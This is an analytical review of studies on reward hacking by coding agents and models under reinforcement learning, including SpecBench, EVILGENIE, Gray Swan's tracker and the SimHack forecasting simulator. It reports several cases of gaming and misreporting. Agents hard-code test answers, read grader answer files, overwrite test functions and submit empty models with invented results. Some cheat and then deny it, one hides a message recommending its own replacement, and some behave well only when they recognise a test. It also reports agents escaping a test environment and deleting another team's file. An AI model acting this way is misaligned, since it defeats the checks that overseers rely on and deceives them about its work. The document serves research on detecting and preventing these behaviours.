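Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data reader that takes about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel that takes about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests that the agent can run while it works. Each visible test checks a single feature, such as one kind of database query. A hidden set, 93 tests on average, combines the features as a real user would but requires nothing that the specification leaves out. The measure of reward hacking is

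gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates, but even the strongest models had a gap.

Because the visible scores hardly differ, the gap nearly equals the share of hidden tests that a model fails. Suppose two models both pass 98% of the visible tests, but one passes 50% of the hidden tests and the other 80%. Their gaps are 48 and 18 points, even if both tried equally hard to do the whole task.

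Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this 65-point gap as deliberate reward hacking.

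Showing the agents harder tests is a better way to check whether they could have done the work. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently write the missing code once the visible tests checked for it. On a task to write a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents were not good enough to do the work.

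The compiler task also produced the clearest exploit, by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A strong agent can therefore special-case tests in elaborate ways even when the average gap is falling.

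A model too weak to pass the visible tests would have almost no gap, so the gap must grow with ability before it shrinks. Every model in SpecBench can already pass the visible tests, so the benchmark's downward trend is weak evidence about how size affects exploitation.

### Counting exploits instead of failures

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming contest problems, each in a folder with its test cases and the script that runs them. Agents could read or edit everything in the folder. To detect exploits, Gabor and colleagues held back some tests, checked for changes to the test files, and had language models judge the solutions. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

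The table covers three companies' coding agents on the 145 problems with sound tests.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct solution | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files before testing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Rough shortcut that suits many of the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

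Claude Code's reward hacking rate depends heavily on whether rough shortcuts count. In one case, Claude Code wrote a program that solved small cases properly but printed 0 for every large one, guessing that most of them had that answer. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned but not as reward hacking. Counting such shortcuts would raise the rate from about 2% to 23%.

Hidden tests also identified exploits poorly in the review. The percentages imply that nine solutions across the three agents passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly, three were rough shortcuts, and two were clear exploits. Three other clear exploits did not fit this pattern. Two failed visible tests as well as hidden ones, and one passed every test.

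Gabor and colleagues ran seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the same basic agent software. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems exploited less. Exploitation showed no clear trend by release date across all seven models. But the researchers warn that it may have moved to harder tasks, since a model has less to gain from exploiting a problem it can solve.

A simple formula separates the two effects:

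exploitation rate = share of problems not solved honestly × share of those problems exploited

Suppose one model solves half of its problems honestly and exploits 4% of the rest, while a stronger model solves 90% honestly and exploits 10% of the rest. The stronger model's overall exploitation rate is half the weaker model's, 1% against 2%, even though it exploits 2.5 times as often on the problems it doesn't solve honestly.

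In the table, Claude Code special-cased three times as often as Codex, but it also left more problems without an honest solution. By my count, it special-cased 3 of the 84 problems it did not solve honestly (3.6%), and Codex special-cased 1 of 33 (3.0%). Most of the difference disappears on this measure, although four exploits are far too few for a precise comparison.

Nine other problems had faulty or unfair tests. One had many correct answers, but its test accepted only one. Codex special-cased the tests on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. So Codex, which solved the most problems honestly when the tests were fair, exploited the tests at least as often as the others when honest solutions often could not pass.

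### Harder tasks and models with near-zero rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* identifies exploits from the commands an agent runs rather than from the tests its program fails. It gives 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek access to a simulated computer and tasks with several steps. One task is to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found one where the grader stored the answers, and copied them in two commands. The benchmark counts this as an exploit even though the answers were right, and it does not count honest attempts that fail.

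Exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that was not the strongest in the group. In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

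Models with rates near zero exploited more on harder versions of the tasks. One explanation, proposed with the benchmark, is that post-training suppresses exploitation only while the model can still solve the task honestly. This would also be a threshold, but one of task difficulty, and it would rise as models became more capable. Testing every model on the same tasks would then make the strongest models look the most honest, because those tasks would be furthest below their limits.

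Blocking the available shortcuts reduced exploitation by 5.7 percentage points without changing how often the models succeeded at their tasks. This was a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Because only the environment changed, evaluators who differ in which files the model can access could report very different exploitation rates for the same model.

### The same model before and after reasoning training

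Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning avoids many of these problems, because its size and pretraining data stay the same. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1. In each pair, the developer created the later model by using reinforcement learning to train the earlier one to reason.

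Five of the eight settings are unrelated to coding, and most of the exploits are easy to carry out by design. A sales assistant that is short of its quota can record an invalid sale. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. In one multiple-choice test, the model reads in the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer.

The later model exploited more in all four pairs, with increases of 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model's rate. The increase was smallest for an Olmo model, whose earlier version had already trained on the reasoning of models that had been through reinforcement learning. Averaged over the pairs, exploitation rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that much of the reinforcement learning was on coding problems, so the models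 may have learned similar exploits there.

Ability may still explain part of these increases, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. This explanation works poorly for a multiple-choice question, where the exploit is just to pick the wrong answer.

The researchers also varied how much each model reasoned, without changing the model itself. All six models in this comparison exploited more with a high reasoning limit than with a low one, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models exploited at least as much with no reasoning. More reasoning therefore had a much less consistent effect than reinforcement learning did.

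Among leading models from different companies, Grok 4 exploited most, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 exploited least. In Gabor and colleagues' study, however, Claude Sonnet 3.7 exploited far more than the other models on problems with sound tests. These results do not fit a single ranking of models by their readiness to exploit.

### What capability training did to o3

The July 2026 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, discussed earlier for its GPT-OSS 120B results, also covers a large commercial training run. Højmark and colleagues tested four copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They measured reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

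In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its coding task. Before the test, the researchers trained versions of each copy on synthetic documents. Some described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, and others described the reverse.

| | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
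|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader in a test where it could falsify reports. On 14 coding tasks, the researchers used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later copies increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, company leaders or the law. The copies' behaviour changed much less over training when the documents gave two of those other parties conflicting preferences, which is evidence against the idea that later copies were merely better at absorbing any document.

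The increase was strong on short programming problems and in the promise test, but results were mixed on longer coding exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma. These results come from a single training run, and other runs could differ.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model might learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering its reward. A reward-seeking model might behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

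In the o3 results, the same documents changed the late copy's behaviour about five times as much as the early copy's, in percentage points. Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model more responsive to information about its grader, even if its size and pretraining stay the same, so a fact that has little effect early in training could have a large effect later.

### Copying the fix

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, describes exploits that appeared in ordinary training. The researchers trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models with reinforcement learning on programming, office work and operating a computer through text commands. In some tasks, the answer was still on the computer.

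In bug-fixing tasks, models sometimes searched the project's history, found the fix its programmers later wrote, and copied it. In tasks that required adding a feature, they found the finished code in leftover copies of the software, such as installed packages. In one early run, this copying of finished code occurred in 12.33% of all attempts at the feature tasks and 42.84% of those that earned a reward. The report gives no rate for copying fixes from project history.

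These figures imply that at most about 29% of attempts earned a reward and at most about 16% of attempts were honest solutions. Before training, a Qwen model failed all eight attempts on about 83% of the tasks, so few honest solutions were available to reward instead of copying.

The training method could make this worse because it favours tasks that the model solves occasionally. Under its formula, a task solved in two of the last eight attempts gets about 90 times the weight of one solved every time. This helps a model turn a rare success into a reliable one, but if those two successes came from copying, the trainer would keep returning to the task and reinforcing the copying.

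Looking through a project's history is an everyday skill, so any model trained on programming manuals probably has it. A larger model might search more thoroughly, but the exploit mainly required someone to have left the answer in place. Zhang and colleagues removed the history and the spare copies once they noticed the problem, and protected the test files from changes.

They also found copying during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. Exploits can therefore raise the scores that researchers use to rank models. A study that compared those scores with exploitation rates could find that stronger models exploit more, partly because exploiting had raised their scores.

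### The December 2026 ranking

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 tests of leading models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used exploits in 0.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

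InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

Small differences among the models with the lowest exploit rates mean little. If each scenario had one variant, Gray Swan ran each model 125 times, so a rate of 0.8% is a single exploit and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. But chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

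Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. This might be carelessness rather than an exploit. A model could do badly on such a test without knowing how to manipulate a grader.

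A model's rank is more closely related to its developer than to its size or ability. Two companies hold all seven of the top places, which we would not expect if exploitation simply fell as models improved. Differences in safety training are a more likely explanation, but Gray Swan tested finished products, so its results cannot show which part of each company's training was responsible.

Other evaluators had found plenty of exploitation by leading models only a few months earlier. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 the evaluation group METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. That summer, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and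 most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI may have greatly reduced exploitation between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, or METR's tasks may have offered more tempting exploits than Gray Swan's. Running both models on both sets of tasks would help settle this.

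### What a low rate can mean

None of these studies of released models directly measures the effect of size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their leading models' parameter counts, so researchers measure strength instead, using metrics such as MMLU scores or the share of problems solved. A stronger model may be larger, but it may also have newer pretraining data, more reinforcement learning and more training against exploits. Developers usually change several of these at once.

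A model may rarely use an exploit because it does not know about it, because it knows about it but has no inclination to use it, or because later training has suppressed its inclination to do so. For well-known exploits, ignorance is the least likely explanation in a leading model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated even though they understood that users did not want them to and rejected cheating when asked about it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes mention an instruction not to exploit a test while disobeying it.

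Developers may have suppressed exploitation in released models. NIST notes that they describe efforts to reduce reward hacking both during training and in the models they release. Such suppression can be fragile. In the Qwen2.5 coding experiments, exploitation came back quickly once the flawed reward returned.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, concluded that the task was a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Apollo Research therefore asks whether visible misbehaviour is declining because models are becoming aligned, or only because they are getting better at doing what they believe their graders reward.

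Asking a model to exploit a task, as EleutherAI did, can rule out a lack of knowledge or skill. If the model succeeds but never exploits unasked, briefly training it on a flawed reward would show how quickly the behaviour emerges. Outside researchers can prompt a closed model, but they usually need its developer's help to retrain it on a reward they choose.

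## Predicting when exploitation will take over a training run

Before starting an expensive training run, a developer would want to know whether exploitation is likely to take over and roughly when. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues published SimHack, a simulator that makes this forecast. They built it for exploits that a developer can detect but not easily prevent. Prevention is difficult because complex training environments are hard to secure, and a model that loses reward whenever a detector catches it may learn to hide what it does. With a forecast, the developer can use the detector to choose between training plans without making it part of the reward.

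Deng and colleagues define a training recipe as the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. They recorded 325 GRPO runs under 33 settings, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs took about 9,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips and used medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming.

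In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite the function that tests its solution, much as in *Steering RL Training*. In the other 20, a solution got full marks if it passed the examples in the prompt, so the model could special-case them. The prompt in those runs asked for minimal code that should pass the examples, which comes close to inviting the exploit, although the prompt also said that correctness counts.

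Each response counts as correct, exploiting or other. Exploiting includes failed attempts to overwrite the tests, and correct solutions that come with a test function too weak to catch errors. Special-casing counts as exploiting only if the response passes every printed example and fails every other test, so a partly correct program that passes the examples gets full marks but counts as other. Onset is the step at which half of the rollouts exploit.

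### How SimHack simulates a run

SimHack does not run a language model. It describes each programming problem by three probabilities: that the model solves it, exploits it, or does something else. Deng and colleagues estimate these from responses sampled before reinforcement learning, 1,024 for each of the 992 problems in the overwriting runs. The simulator then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the next batch of problems in the recipe's order, and draw a random outcome for each rollout from that problem's three probabilities.
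2. Score the outcomes and compute each one's advantage within its group, as GRPO does.
3. Shift the probabilities on every problem, including those outside the batch, according to which behaviour earned an above-average score.
4. Use the new probabilities for the next batch.

To illustrate one step with invented numbers, suppose the model solves problem A 5% of the time and exploits it 2% of the time, and solves problem B 30% of the time and exploits it 1% of the time. The simulator draws 16 rollouts for A and gets one exploit and 15 failures. The exploit's advantage is 3.87, or about 0.24 when averaged over the 16 rollouts. Suppose each unit of this average raises the log-odds of exploiting, relative to failing, by 2 on A and by 1 on B. The chance of exploiting then rises from 2% to 3.2% on A and from 1% to about 1.3% on B, even though the model has not attempted B.

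The real simulator averages the signal over a batch of 16 problems and spreads each shift over several steps. It also makes part of the shift depend on how far the behaviour has already moved.

Deng and colleagues use data from real runs, which they call reference runs, to estimate how strongly one problem affects another in the simulator. The 992 problems form nearly a million ordered pairs, far too many to estimate one by one, so each problem gets a few numbers for its effect on the others and a few for their effect on it. Deng and colleagues adjust these numbers until the simulated mix of behaviours matches the reference runs as closely as possible at each step.

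For a new recipe, they keep those numbers fixed, measure the target model's starting probabilities, and simulate the run 100 times. The outcomes are random, so the simulated runs differ and give a range of likely onsets rather than a single step.

### Forecasts for new recipes

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten overwriting runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all under one recipe. They then forecast the median onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model and trained that model ten times under each. For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the median of the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

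| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, same as in the reference runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most exploited problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most exploited problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
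| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the five real runs. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that it put all eight in the right order.)

The zeros in the top row overstate how well both methods predict onset. Deng and colleagues set a run's onset to the last step if it never reaches 50%, so both methods presumably scored perfectly because exploitation rarely or never took over at the lower learning rate. Excluding that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

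The errors in the right-hand column are large because runs with identical recipes have very different onsets. When the most exploited problems came last, the medians of two sets of five runs differed by 44.5% on average. Such scatter would make reward hacking hard to anticipate, because all of those runs had the same starting rate. The study did not compare these models with uninformed ones, so it cannot show whether prior knowledge makes the scatter worse.

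This scatter also limits how well anyone can measure SimHack's accuracy. Two equally noisy estimates differ by about 1.4 times as much, on average, as each differs from the truth. A forecast that matched every recipe's true median would therefore still miss the median of five real runs by about 17%. SimHack's error of 11.3% is smaller than that, which must be partly luck. Its real error could be anywhere from very small to roughly the reported figure.

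A cautious developer would care less about the median than about how long training can safely last. Deng and colleagues therefore also forecast the step that 80% of runs reach before exploitation takes over, and penalized forecasts that were too late four times as heavily as those that were equally too early. SimHack's average loss was 0.079, almost the same as the 0.083 for the five real runs. SimHack did better on four recipes and worse on three.

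However, the method takes much less compute than real runs. The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of chip time. A single run of the larger model takes about 49, so five real runs for each of eight recipes would take nearly 2,000. The 133 hours exclude the sampling before training, which generates 1,024 responses for each of 992 problems. That is about a million responses, as many as roughly 20 average runs of the larger model generate at the default setting. But a developer needs to do this sampling only once for each starting model, and generating responses takes less compute than training on them.

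### From 0.6 to 4 billion parameters

The forecast's success across model sizes is also evidence against a capacity threshold between those sizes. The forecast took its starting probabilities from the larger model and used the smaller one only to estimate how reinforcement on one problem changes behaviour on the others. If the larger model had begun to exploit through an ability the smaller one lacked, data from the smaller model should have predicted the larger model's behaviour poorly.

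One of the eight recipes changed only the model's size, keeping the problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts from the reference runs. SimHack's error on this recipe was 13.8%, close to its errors on recipes that also changed something else. For this exploit, behaviour therefore seems to change smoothly as model size increases almost sevenfold.

The result covers a narrow range, though. Both models could already overwrite a test function, so neither was below the threshold for this exploit, if it has one. The evidence for special-casing is more limited, since Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to five runs of the smaller model and compared it with five runs of the larger one under a single recipe. An exploit that takes several difficult steps could still appear suddenly between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and a simulator fitted to a model that never performed it would have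 no data from which to predict it.

### The order of problems and the number of rollouts

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to look for a curriculum, or ordering of the same problems, that would delay exploitation. They designed several by hand, simulated them, and trained the larger model on the four that looked most promising. On average, exploitation took over after 96.6% more training steps than under four ordinary orderings: random, easiest first, most exploited first and most exploited last.

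The chosen curricula delayed exploitation without reducing honest work. Before onset, models trained on them wrote correct, non-exploiting code 4.7% more often, in relative terms, than models trained on the ordinary orderings.

The simulator's contribution to the delay is less clear, because people designed the curricula with the same goal in mind. Training on some of the designs that SimHack rated poorly would show whether it had picked the right ones. The rank correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real onset across the eight curricula is little evidence that SimHack can tell one good curriculum from another. A forecast that correctly placed the four chosen curricula after the four ordinary ones, but ordered each group at random, would average about 0.76.

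Putting the easiest problems first is common practice, yet in these experiments exploitation took over earlier with that order than with many others. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the order concentrates hard problems late in training, where correct solutions are rare and exploits have little competition. GRPO's advantage calculation makes this plausible, because a single exploit among 15 failures gets an advantage of 3.87, but only 0.88 if eight of those other rollouts are correct. Prime Intellect saw a similar pattern with its planted words, which spread fastest when the model had almost no chance of earning the visible reward.

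More rollouts per problem also tended to make exploitation take over after fewer training steps. A group of 64 rollouts is about four times as likely as a group of 16 to contain a rare exploit. When a group contains one exploit, the push toward it is about half as strong in the larger group, because the exploit is a smaller share of the group. The average push therefore roughly doubles. But a run with 64 rollouts per problem also samples four times as many responses at each step, so the model will have produced more responses before exploitation takes over unless that happens in a quarter as many steps or fewer. Whether larger groups are riskier depends on whether the developer plans the run in training steps or in rollouts.

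Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Applying it to an easy-first run might show whether weaker competition on the later problems explains the earlier onset.

### When a higher starting rate does not mean an earlier onset

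Deng and colleagues conclude that the starting rate alone does not reliably predict the onset, and that a higher starting rate need not mean an earlier one. This seems to contradict Prime Intellect's results, in which common words generally took over sooner than rare ones.

The comparison of planted words changed only the word and kept the model, prompt and recipe fixed, so the runs differed mainly in their starting rate. SimHack compared eight target recipes, all starting from the same copy of Qwen3-4B and the same problems. The starting rate was therefore the same for each, and any consistent difference in onset had to come from the recipe.

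Both results fit the square-root formula for planted words, in which a more common exploit spreads sooner only if the updates are equally strong. If one run's exploit is four times as common as another's but its updates are a third as strong, it takes one and a half times as long to spread. Prime Intellect's runs with "silver" also suggest this, since the onset changed with the visible reward even though the word and the prompts stayed the same.

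An average starting rate also leaves out which problems the exploit appears on. Suppose a model uses the exploit in 1% of its rollouts on 99 of the 992 problems and never on the rest. The average is 0.1% whatever order the problems come in, but the order affects how early training can reinforce the exploit. Each step covers 16 problems, with a group of 16 rollouts for each. If the 99 problems come first, about 14 groups will contain an exploit in the first six steps. In a random order, only one or two will. If the 99 problems come last, training cannot reinforce the exploit until around step 56, near the end of the first pass through the problems.

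Some exploits also transfer more easily between problems. At the start of the special-casing runs, wrong programs that happened to pass the printed examples were fairly common and clear special-casing was much rarer, but special-casing eventually dominated. One likely reason is that returning a few known answers works on almost any problem, while a wrong method that happens to pass helps only on the problem it was written for.

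SimHack can estimate which problems are most likely to start this spread. For the problem it ranked highest, the model's program returned the expected answers for three particular grids and zero for every other grid. Deng and colleagues suggest inspecting highly ranked problems before an expensive run. Training without these problems would show whether they start the spread or are only where the special-casing is easiest to see.

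Prior knowledge that raises an exploit's starting rate should therefore make its onset earlier if everything else stays the same. But if two models also differ in their training problems, learning rate or ability to solve the tasks honestly, the one that exploits more at the start could well take longer to reach the point where it exploits half the time.

### Exploits that the forecast leaves out

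SimHack's forecasts apply only to the problems in its reference runs, because it fits separate parameters to each problem. A developer who replaced half of the problems would need reference runs for the new ones. This limitation may not be permanent. Deng and colleagues mention an earlier simulator, GPTfluence, which predicts how training examples affect a model's errors, even for examples that were not in its own data.

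The need for a detector is harder to remove. If the model found a third exploit, such as ending the program before the tests run, those responses would count as "other" under Deng and colleagues' labels, and SimHack models no direct effect of "other" responses on other problems. A forecast that overwriting would stay rare for 200 steps could then be correct even if the new exploit took over at step 50.

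Methods that monitor a run in progress, such as the recognition score in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* and EleutherAI's indicator, have the same limitation. In a test of the indicator that used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, its early trend perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later passed a rate of 10% from ten in which it did not. However, eight of the ten came from models trained on unrelated data, which made them easy to distinguish from the six. The indicator's estimates were also far too low at first, about three in a billion when the measured rate was three in 10,000.

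A broader label could cover some unlisted exploits. A developer with a stricter grader could flag as suspicious any response that passes the training tests but fails the stricter ones, however it passed. This would mix exploits with honest mistakes, as hidden tests often do, but a simulator could at least forecast when flagged responses as a whole would become common.

Many rewards have no stricter grader. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before the model learned these habits and changed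 the environments to stop it from learning them again.

Forecasting from reference runs would also have been difficult because the environments changed so often. By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and flawed rewards were accumulating faster than staff could remove or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.
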